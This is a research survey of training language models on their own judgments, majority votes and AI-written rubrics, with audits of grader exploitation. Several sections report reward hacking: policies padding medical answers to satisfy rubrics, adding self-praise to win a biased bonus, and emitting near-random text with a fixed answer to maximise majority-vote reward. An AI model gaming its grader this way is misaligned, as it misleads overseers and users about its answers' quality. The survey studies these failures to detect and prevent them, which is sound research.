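DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to assess its own proofs, but its grader was first trained on mathematicians' scores. It is less clear what a model could learn from its own judgments without an answer key, reference or stronger model to correct them. Training on those judgments alone cannot create information that the model lacks, as Huang, Block and colleagues acknowledge in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), but it could make existing knowledge easier to use. For example, a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of four may recognize the correct attempt when it reads all four, and training could then make that attempt its usual answer.

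### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a quantity that measures how much a model could gain this way. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average quality of a policy's answers, such as their accuracy. A grader $g$ gives each answer a score $s_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. The weights define a new distribution over answers, and the generation-verification gap is the improvement in quality:

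$$\pi_g(y|x) \propto \pi(y|x)\,w\big(s_g(x,y)\big), \qquad \mathrm{gap}(\pi,g) = J(\pi_g) - J(\pi).$$

In self-grading, the policy and the grader are the same model. Suppose that 40% of a policy's answers to a problem are correct, and that it accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, $0.32/(0.32+0.18) = 64\%$ are correct, a gap of 24 points over the accuracy of all its answers. Song and colleagues also divide this gap by the room left for improvement, here 60 points, to get a relative gap of 40%.

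The weights only compare answers to the same prompt, so an accurate grader can still have a gap of zero. For example, a policy might get 90% of its attempts right on easy problems and 10% on hard ones. A grader that accepts every answer to an easy problem and gives the same low score to every answer to a hard one would be right 90% of the time, but it would never separate a correct answer from a wrong one to the same problem. RLRF's reward model may have had this weakness with biographies.

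If training reproduces the reweighted distribution with a loss in quality of at most $\varepsilon$, the policy improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. This result holds for one round, regardless of how the model judges. It does not show that the gap is positive, and measuring the gap requires the true answers that self-grading is meant to avoid needing. Some of the models that Song and colleagues trained improved by more than the gap because they had learned the required answer format.

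The team measured the gap for base models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all from 2024 or earlier, with 128 answers per problem and one judgment of each answer. With nearly every grading prompt, the smallest models had no positive gap on GSM8K and MATH, although they solved some of the problems. When the models reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute. In one check, every model's most common score was 10, so the models overrated their own answers. Selecting answers by score can still work despite this bias, as long as wrong answers get a 10 less often than correct ones.

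The gap depended on the task. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of the trivia questions in Natural Questions correctly, and checking its own answers added at most 0.3 points. It solved only 8.8% of 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, but the gap was 17.0 points, so the solutions it accepted were correct almost three times as often as its solutions overall. The smaller Qwen2 models had gaps of about zero on Sudoku, which suggests that they couldn't reliably check a completed grid, even though doing so is simple in principle.

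Song and colleagues explain the trivia result by noting that recalling an answer and checking it require the same knowledge. This seems to conflict with the finding that confidence-ranked pairs reduced errors in biographies, but a model can make a biography more accurate by leaving out a doubtful claim, which isn't an option when a trivia question needs an answer.

Repeated self-training soon stopped producing a useful signal. For Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The chance of finding a correct answer among many samples also fell, perhaps because the models rejected correct answers they rarely generated.

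### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues propose an explanation for why self-grading can work at all. In their account, the model already rates good answers highly but seldom produces them. They define sharpening as any process that shifts probability toward answers with a high self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. For their theorems, they use the simplest such score, the log-probability that the starting model gives to the whole answer:

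$$r_{\text{self}}(y|x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x).$$

Calculating this score for a given answer is easy, but finding the answer with the highest score can be intractable, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Choosing the most likely token at each step does not reliably find that answer.

One way to sharpen a model is to sample $N$ answers to each prompt and train the model to imitate the likeliest. Another is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The cost of the first method depends on coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to its likeliest answer $y^*$:

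$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)|x)}\right].$$

If that probability is 2% for every prompt, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 50, and 50 samples have a 64% chance of including the likeliest answer. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any method needs grows at least in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Imitation comes close to this minimum if the model being trained can represent the distribution of the selected answers. Their guarantees for reinforcement learning also require the likeliest answer to be more probable than every other answer by a fixed margin. Reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on $C_{\text{cov}}$ by deliberately exploring unlikely answers, but only for model classes with a suitable structure.

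These theorems are about finding the most likely answer, which may be false. The team used experiments to test the separate hypothesis that likely answers tend to be correct. Correct answers tended to have higher probabilities in every combination of model and task they examined. Selecting the most likely of 50 samples often beat ordinary decoding but sometimes did worse. Weak models gave a poor signal, and the selection could favor short answers that skipped useful reasoning.

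Training Phi-3.5-Mini on its own likeliest answers raised its accuracy by 19% on MATH and 1.8% on GSM8K, compared with the starting model under ordinary decoding. The researchers chose combinations of model and dataset that had looked promising in the sampling test and reported the best checkpoint, so a typical gain is probably smaller. The theory leaves open whether a richer self-reward, such as a written critique, would work better than the model's probability for its answer.

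### A grader that shares the policy's mistakes

A small example shows how self-training can fail without any visible sign. Suppose that every problem has two plausible answers and that the policy gives its favorite with probability 60%. The favorite is right on half of the problems, so overall accuracy is 50%. If we reward each answer with the policy's own log-probability for it, with $\beta = 1$, the best new policy under the penalized objective squares the old probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The favorite's probability becomes $0.36/(0.36+0.16) = 69\%$. In the next round, the new policy is both the grader and the starting point.

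| Rounds of training | Probability of the favorite (%) | Accuracy where the favorite is right (%) | Accuracy where it is wrong (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 1 | 69 | 69 | 31 | 50 |
| 2 | 84 | 84 | 16 | 50 |
| Many | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The policy's average reward rises in every round, but its accuracy never changes. The grader fails on exactly the problems where the policy does badly, because both favor the same wrong answer. An outside grader that accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of which answer the policy favors, would raise accuracy from 50% to 69% in one round of filtering.

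If the model's most likely answer were right on 75% of the problems, self-training would raise accuracy from 55% to 75% and then stop. An early gain therefore does not show that the model can correct its confident mistakes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar limit for training on majority votes, which pushes the probability of the most likely answer toward 1 whether or not it is correct. The proof covers only a single prompt, so it leaves out learning across problems, which could in practice correct some of the model's wrong answers.

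### Self-correction and rewarded reflection

Early tests were discouraging. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, cite the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* as evidence that apparent self-correction was often illusory or depended on someone telling the model which answers were wrong. This fits the result in *Self-Refine*, where ChatGPT failed to find its own arithmetic errors. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the policy graded its own answers with a five-point prompt and trained on the results, but it improved unevenly across types of task. Song and colleagues cite that paper as an earlier case in which improvement faded after a few rounds.

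Later reasoning models do revise wrong answers, and Zhao and colleagues try to explain why reinforcement learning taught them to do this when imitation had not. They divide the policy's behavior into writing an answer and deciding whether to keep it. A reward for the final answer gives both parts the same advantage. A KL penalty has one term per token, so a 500-token attempt contributes 500 terms and the decision after it contributes about one. Zhao and colleagues argue that imitation resembles this penalty with no reward to balance it, so a model learns to write "I made a mistake" without learning when to write it. They cite Kang and colleagues (2025), who varied the share of successful corrections in the training data and found that the rate at which the trained models turned a wrong answer into a right one stayed at 3–5%.

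In arithmetic experiments by Zhao and colleagues, reinforcement learning improved the model's decisions more than its answers. The reward in their analysis depends on the true answer, so the analysis explains how a model can learn to check itself from outside feedback, but not how it could learn this alone.

Bensal and colleagues used outside feedback to train the policy's reflections directly. They rewarded the policy's comment on a failed attempt if the next attempt succeeded, and GRPO reinforced only the comment's tokens. A program determined whether an attempt was wrong, so the policy never had to judge this itself.

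The team tested the method on function calling, where the model must choose a software tool and its inputs, and on Countdown. In Countdown, the model gets three or four numbers and must write an equation that uses each of them once to reach a target, such as 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23. The table shows average accuracy across the trained models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Untrained, first attempt (%) | Untrained, after reflection (%) | Trained, first attempt (%) | Trained, after reflection (%) |
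|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (4 models) | 52.9 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 65.3 |
| Countdown (6 models) | 14.6 | 19.4 | 26.9 | 35.5 |

Accuracy after reflection rose by 9.0 points on function calling and 16.0 on Countdown. The test sets contain 12,000 and 15,000 examples, so the choice of examples cannot explain these gains. But most of the improvement came in the first attempt, before the model wrote any reflection. On Countdown, first attempts improved by 12.3 points, while the benefit of reflecting and retrying grew from 4.8 to 8.6 points.

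After training on Countdown, the models scored slightly lower on average on GSM8K and MATH, which gives little support to Bensal and colleagues' suggestion that training on reflections improved the models' reasoning in general. More likely, the models learned something specific to Countdown, because the same parameters produce the reflections and the answers. The results also lack two useful controls: a second attempt without a reflection, and ordinary GRPO on the first attempt.

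Two projects from 2026 use the same kind of check in tasks with many steps. One of them, *R³L*, also has the policy reflect and retry, and adds supervised training on corrections that passed a check. Averaged over training, Qwen2.5-7B's second attempt earned a higher reward than its first in 73.9% of cases on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and in 36.5% on WebShop, a simulated online store. For most models and tasks, retrying barely helped at the start, so the skill came from training.

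In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), a model reads attempts at a batch of tasks and writes new instructions for the model that acts. Its reward is the acting model's average score when retrying the same tasks with those instructions. This measures whether the instructions work, but instructions that fit only those tasks would also score well.

### Majority votes and confidence

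The purest form of self-training uses no outside check. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. Answers that matched it received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on either majority votes or true answers, and its accuracy was averaged over three sets of contest problems not used in training. With training problems from MATH or past AIME contests, majority votes did about as well as true answers, and accuracy roughly doubled. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy with majority votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy from training on true answers, and then collapsed.

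The reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Identical answers always agree with the majority, so this strategy earns the maximum reward. In the numerical example, the policy puts more probability on the answers it already favored, but here it went further and stopped solving the problems.

The choice of model weakens the early result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, so some of the improvement in the early result may not have depended on the votes. Random rewards helped the model little on AIME 2025, which was among the contests in the early experiment, but Shafayat and colleagues' main comparison averages AIME 2025 with older contests.

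They tried three remedies. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1% of DAPO was enough. The second was to take the majority-vote labels from the frozen starting model. Some of these labels are wrong, but the policy can't change them by making its answers agree, and training stayed stable with similar accuracy. The third was to keep only the easiest third of the problems, chosen by the size of the majority, which requires no answer key. The policy trained on them three times without collapsing. Large majorities are presumably right more often, so the labels would contain fewer errors.

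Later experiments with other models were less favorable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority votes and self-certainty, a reward for the model's confidence in its own tokens. In long training runs on mathematics, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable with majority votes, and it collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the general model of the same size, failed on science questions with both rewards.

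The two rewards also damage models differently. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge after their mathematical training had collapsed. Models trained on majority votes scored about as well as before, probably because they had learned to put an agreed wrong answer in the final box without changing most of their reasoning. Models trained on confidence got worse on these other tasks too, because they had concentrated their probability on a small set of tokens.

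*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) explains this pattern of early success and later collapse by saying that training sharpens the starting model. It reports that small training sets prevent collapse, so the method suits adapting a model to a particular set of test problems. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without their answers. The policy's sampled answers to each problem soon all matched, and the updates then stopped. But the gain over a majority vote among the starting model's answers was limited.

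The 2026 study also finds that incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning, an effect that analyzing one problem at a time would miss. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), which examines why majority votes can track training with true answers, says it is still unsettled under what conditions training without labels works.

### Rubrics and critiques from the policy

Written criteria might give a model more information for its judgments than a vote does. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewarded a policy's reasoning only by rubrics that the policy had proposed, with no reward for correct answers. The policy's reasoning ability improved steadily, while random scores between 0 and 1 brought no improvement and led to sudden drops after about 200 steps. This control is valuable after *Spurious Rewards* because it shows that the rubric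 scores carried information, though not how long the improvement would last.

Most systems use self-critique alongside an outcome reward. In *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, the policy compares its own solutions in pairs. Each solution earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *AudioRSI* adds the average to the solution's outcome reward with equal weight. If the outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer can never score higher than a correct one. When every answer in a group is wrong, the critique scores alone determine which ones the policy learns from.

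Kimi K2, a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, used self-critique on a much larger scale. The model judged its own answers against rubrics, and tasks with checkable answers kept its critic accurate. Such tasks can correct the critic when it misjudges a calculation or a program, but it is less clear how much they improve its judgment of qualities that no program can check, such as tact or good organization.

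Research plans are a difficult case of this kind. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the instructions for writing a plan forbid the model to praise its own solution or claim to have run experiments. Both would be easy ways to get a higher score from a lenient grader. A higher score from the training grader is therefore weak evidence of better plans, and one from a stronger grader using the same rubric may not be conclusive either. Mahmoud and colleagues found cases in which strong judges preferred the trained model when given the rubric but the untrained model when not.

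### How good a grader has to be

Optimists about self-grading can reply that checking is often easier than producing, and that a checker does not have to be very good. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) supports the second claim with a proof for a simplified model of reasoning, in which the policy proposes a step, checks it and tries again if the check rejects it. With unlimited attempts, checking improves accuracy as long as the share of good steps rejected and the share of bad steps accepted add up to less than 1.

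For instance, suppose 80% of proposed steps are good, and the checker rejects 30% of good steps and accepts 60% of bad ones. Then $0.56/(0.56+0.12) = 82.4\%$ of accepted steps are good. On a problem with ten steps, accuracy rises from 10.7% to 14.3%, even though the checker misses most errors.

The theorem assumes that the grader's error rates are the same throughout. A grader that always prefers the policy's most likely output breaks this assumption, because it makes no errors where that output is right and always errs elsewhere. Yu, Xia and colleagues also used labels from an expert verifier, such as a set of rules, to train small models to check steps. Reinforcement learning then made the models check themselves more often but did not reliably reduce their checking errors.

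A checker that is good enough for retrying can still be too noisy to serve as a reward. *RLVP* (2026) used a copy of the policy as a critic to detect broken rules in the work of AI agents. In one experiment, where every attempt failed at the task, the critic caught all the violations that a program caught. Rewards from the program worked in every run, but rewards from the critic had no effect. A frozen critic failed in the same way, and the paper attributes this to false alarms, at a rate of about 6%. If 5 steps in 100 break a rule, such a critic would flag those 5 and about 6 others, so more than half of its penalties would be undeserved. It also missed nearly all violations that it could detect only by remembering earlier actions, such as overwriting a file without reading it first, and larger critics did no better.

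Combining different checks can help if they make different mistakes. When Song and colleagues accepted an answer only if it passed three kinds of self-check, Qwen2-72B's gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

Developers can also train the grader against outside evidence. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a critic reads a web page's code and list of requirements but cannot run the page. During training, browser tests show which requirements the page meets, and the critic earns a reward for identifying them correctly. Training also rewards critiques that lead to a better page, but only after that. Once trained, the critic can work without the browser.

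Most of the lasting successes have some such source of outside information, though the form varies.

| Method | What the model judges | Source of outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Bensal and colleagues | Its own failed attempts | A program that checks the result |
| Shafayat and colleagues, with early stopping | Agreement among its answers | A small set of known answers |
| *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* | The code of web pages | Browser tests |
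| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Its own proofs | Mathematicians' scores |
| Knowledge-level consistency training | Claims in its answers | Retrieved Wikipedia text |
| RLRF | Answers from a copy of itself | GPT-4's feedback, worked solutions and Wikipedia |

Outside information that is supplied only once becomes less useful as training proceeds. Song and colleagues paired different models as policy and grader and found that the gap was smaller with a stronger policy and the same grader, because the remaining errors were harder to detect. DeepSeek's team ran into this problem as its policy improved, so it kept retraining the grader on newly labeled proofs.

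## Audits of the grader during training

The training reward can rise because the policy is writing better answers or because it is exploiting its grader's mistakes. To tell which, researchers can save copies of the policy during training and have stronger graders that were not used in training rescore the copies' answers. If these graders use the same rubric, a gap between their scores and the training reward suggests grading errors. Graders that judge without the rubric can also notice faults it leaves out.

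### The same rubric under stronger graders

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published an audit of this kind in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with an automatically generated rubric. They ran the training twice in each domain, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and more expensive. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers.

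On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and in most of its errors it gave credit that the panel withheld.

Those figures do not show what happens once the policy adapts to its grader. The team therefore measured how much of the credit that the policy had just gained was undeserved. Let $A_t$ be the set of criteria, across all test prompts, that the training grader credits at check $t$ but did not credit at the previous check, 25 steps earlier. Let $U_t$ be the part of that set that all three panel members reject. If criterion $c$ has weight $w_c$, the exploitation rate is

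$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in U_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}.$$

Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3. The rate is then 30%. If the panel splits over a criterion, the credit does not count as undeserved.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The team repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run on policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

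Training with the weak grader still helped at first. In medicine, the panel's average score for the policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the policy similarly rose from 21.4 to a peak of 29.3 after 200 steps, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, but the loss calculated from its scores is about a fifth. With the strong grader, the policy reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6.

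The exploitation rate probably overstates how much of the total reward is wrong, because it covers only new credits. A policy's answers vary from one sample to the next, so a borderline criterion can lose its credit and regain it, and each regained credit counts as new. Graders are also more likely to err on borderline criteria. When real improvement slows, these criteria make up a larger share of new credits, so the rate can rise even if the policy exploits the grader no more than before. The falling HealthBench score is therefore stronger evidence of harm than the rate alone.

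### What the graders got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe 53,447 cases in which the grader gave undeserved credit, and a smaller model to sort the descriptions. In 36.0% of the cases, the grader gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

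The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might prevent many errors of the first type, though the team did not test this.

### How reliable the panel is

The panel consists of AI models, so it can make the same mistakes as the grader it is checking. To test the panel, the team compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per domain. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passes and fails and has a maximum of 100.

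| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel, unanimous rejection | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By this measure the panel was no better than the strong training grader. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may therefore have been deserved, which weakens the team's claim that its exploitation rates are lower bounds. The contrast between the two training graders is better supported. They differ by only four to six points here, although their training runs turned out very differently. The experts judged answers by older GPT-4 models against other rubrics, so the comparison tests the panel's general competence, not its accuracy on the trained policy's answers.

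### When the rubric is incomplete

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model with those from the end of the strong-grader medical run. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

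The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On HealthBench prompts the pattern was the same but much weaker, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

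Even without the rubric, the judges had criteria to follow. Their instructions asked them to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This counted against the trained model, whose answers were almost three times as long as the original model's. Many users would probably share these preferences, but the team checked the panel against experts only on single criteria, not on which whole answer was better.

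The factual ratings also need careful interpretation because the scale counts false claims. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with three or four errors gets a 3, so a longer answer can lose points even if the share of its claims that are false is unchanged. The team compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more of the criteria asking for content tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of false claims showed no relation (−0.01). Much of the fall in factual correctness may therefore come from answers that make more claims at about the same error rate.

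Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the weighting of the rubrics caused the problem. They sorted 12,956 criteria into groups. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a warning or a format, held 90.2% of the weight, and those that require the answer to be correct or to avoid a fault held 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault-avoidance criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

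This explanation is plausible, because it is much easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. But the link is correlational. The study did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline went away, and it used only one training seed per setting.

When the untrained model was shown the medical criteria, it met 75% of them by weight, about twice the share met by the model trained with the weak grader, which did not see them. The untrained model could therefore already produce most of the required content, and training may largely have taught it to guess what a rubric would list.

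### Graders with a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which of the grader's biases the policy is exploiting or when it began to do so. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on scores from an ordinary AI judge plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They kept the ordinary score separate, so they could see when the policy began to gain the bonus to the detriment of that score.

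The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. The table gives the step at which the exploitation began and the final score on a benchmark for the same kind of task. A policy trained without any bonus scored 33.3 on the instruction-following benchmark and 47.4 on HealthBench.

| Training data | Feature that earned the bonus | Start of exploitation (step) | Final benchmark score |
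|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Exploitation generally began earlier for features that were relatively common in good answers during the first 60 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on real quality spreads such a feature as a side effect, until the policy learns to raise its reward through the feature itself. Exploitation of self-praise, which was initially more common in poor answers, took longest to appear but did the most damage on both datasets, so a short trial run could miss the worst problem.

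A general benchmark could also fail to reveal self-praise. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the self-praising model from the instruction-following run scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3.

The experiment confirms that a biased reward can cause this kind of decline, which Mahmoud and colleagues could only infer. But a fixed bonus for one feature is cruder than the many small biases of a real grader, and the "clean" score also came from an AI judge.

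### Rubrics written by AI models

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics before any training, using questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. A model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 then sees the rubric and writes an answer meant to score well, whether or not it is honest. Another model grades this answer and a prepared honest one. Claude Opus 5 also checks the first answer against a record of what the evidence supports. The rubric fails if the first answer is dishonest and scores at least as high as the honest one.

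In one case, the question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. The generated rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be derived scored 36.

Across 150 questions, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 questions chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rate ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the record of supported claims never failed on these 45, partly because the test uses the same record to decide which answers are dishonest.

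Asking for a rubric that rewards faithful use of the evidence lowered three generators' failure rates on the hard questions, from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36%, and 67% to 49%. Only the last drop was statistically significant, and that was without correcting for the three comparisons.

The rates also depend heavily on the model that checks for dishonesty. Qin and colleagues changed only this model, keeping 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6-sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Results from any audit that relies on one strong judge may likewise depend on the choice of judge. The test also gives the rubric to the model that tries to exploit it, whereas a policy in training must find the rubric's weaknesses through its rewards.

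### Relevance to factual writing and mathematics

Medical and science answers are full of factual claims, so the audits bear fairly directly on long factual writing. The finding about incomplete rubrics probably applies best to such writing. It resembles the ablation by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, in which rewarding detail made answers less helpful. The exploitation rates apply less well because these graders relied on the rubric and their own knowledge, and a grader that looks up evidence for each claim will make different mistakes.

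The audits matter little for mathematics problems with an answer key, since a program can check the final number. They matter more when a grader reads the reasoning. Crediting an unstated step would be a serious error in a proof, and the small grader that Mang and colleagues trained did give full marks to some faulty solutions. DeepSeek's second-level check guards against a different error, in which the grader reports faults that don't exist. None of these audits tracked a policy that was learning to write proofs.

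### Better graders and earlier stopping

Replacing the weak grader with the strong one had the clearest benefit in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. At step 450, it raised the HealthBench score by 3.9 points. In ratings without the rubric, it reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

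Stopping the weak-grader run at its HealthBench peak would have saved 1.5 points. The training reward gives no hint of when to stop, because it keeps rising, and a frontier panel is expensive to run at every check. The team therefore proposed a measure that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ while it can see the rubric $C$, and the measure compares how probable these answers are with and without the rubric:

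$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\ell(y\,|\,x) - \ell(y\,|\,x,C)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the policy's average log-probability per token. The value is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, and its correlation with that score was between 0.91 and 0.97.

The measure can help detect a weak grader, but it can't detect criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, it kept improving until the end, although judges who weren't given the rubric preferred the original model.

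Researchers can also use training logs to decide when to stop. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers and looks for a shortcut that is spreading, without access to the clean score. Its best version located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average across the six runs. Two monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six. This comparison used only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it does not measure false alarms.

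### Rubric dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the cheap grader but changed the reward. At each training step, it ignores a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria. It scores every answer in a group on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make shortcuts less dependable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points because of a single criterion, while another leads by 6 points across six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 3 points on average. But the first lead is either 6 or 0, while the second is usually between 2 and 4, so broad improvements give a steadier signal. The team offers this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

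GPT-4o-mini graded the answers of Qwen3 models of three sizes during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the models' answers to new prompts from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The late averages below cover steps 400 to 600.

| Domain and model size | Peak, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 30% dropout | Late average, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
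| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In every row, the peak without dropout is higher than the late averages with it, so stopping at the right time would have helped more. But finding the right time requires the expensive judge, and the peaks are partly due to luck in measurement.

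The science gains of 2 to 7 points appear at every model size and dropout rate. The medical gains are less certain. Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated only a few runs, including the 4B medical run with 50% dropout, and their second attempt at that one averaged 23.1, about the same as with no dropout. Their refinement, which drops similar criteria together, added 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in the comparisons they report. The largest of those gains comes from this setting, but it is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary runs, and the refinement shows no gain over the stronger one.

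Dropout also cannot supply a criterion that the rubric never contained.

### Penalties and hardened rubrics

If rubrics reward content too much, an obvious remedy is to add criteria that penalize faults. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing this but did not do so themselves. Earlier evidence is mixed. Such criteria made no difference in Gunjal and colleagues' medical runs. The method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* helped, but it changed the grouping as well as the penalties, so the improvement may not be due to the penalties alone.

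In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find a rubric's missing criteria before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets the whole rubric but fails the task, and a judge that cannot see the rubric confirms the failure. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer no longer passes. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In the paper's simplest example, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric also checks the continent.

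With the revised rubrics, the grader scored the better of two answers higher 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the unrevised rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. On the mathematics part of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.2%. The number of criteria barely changed, so the gain came from better criteria. Each revised criterion must state the facts or values needed to judge whether an answer meets it. In mathematics, the model may therefore work out the answer while writing the rubric, which would give the grader something to check answers against.

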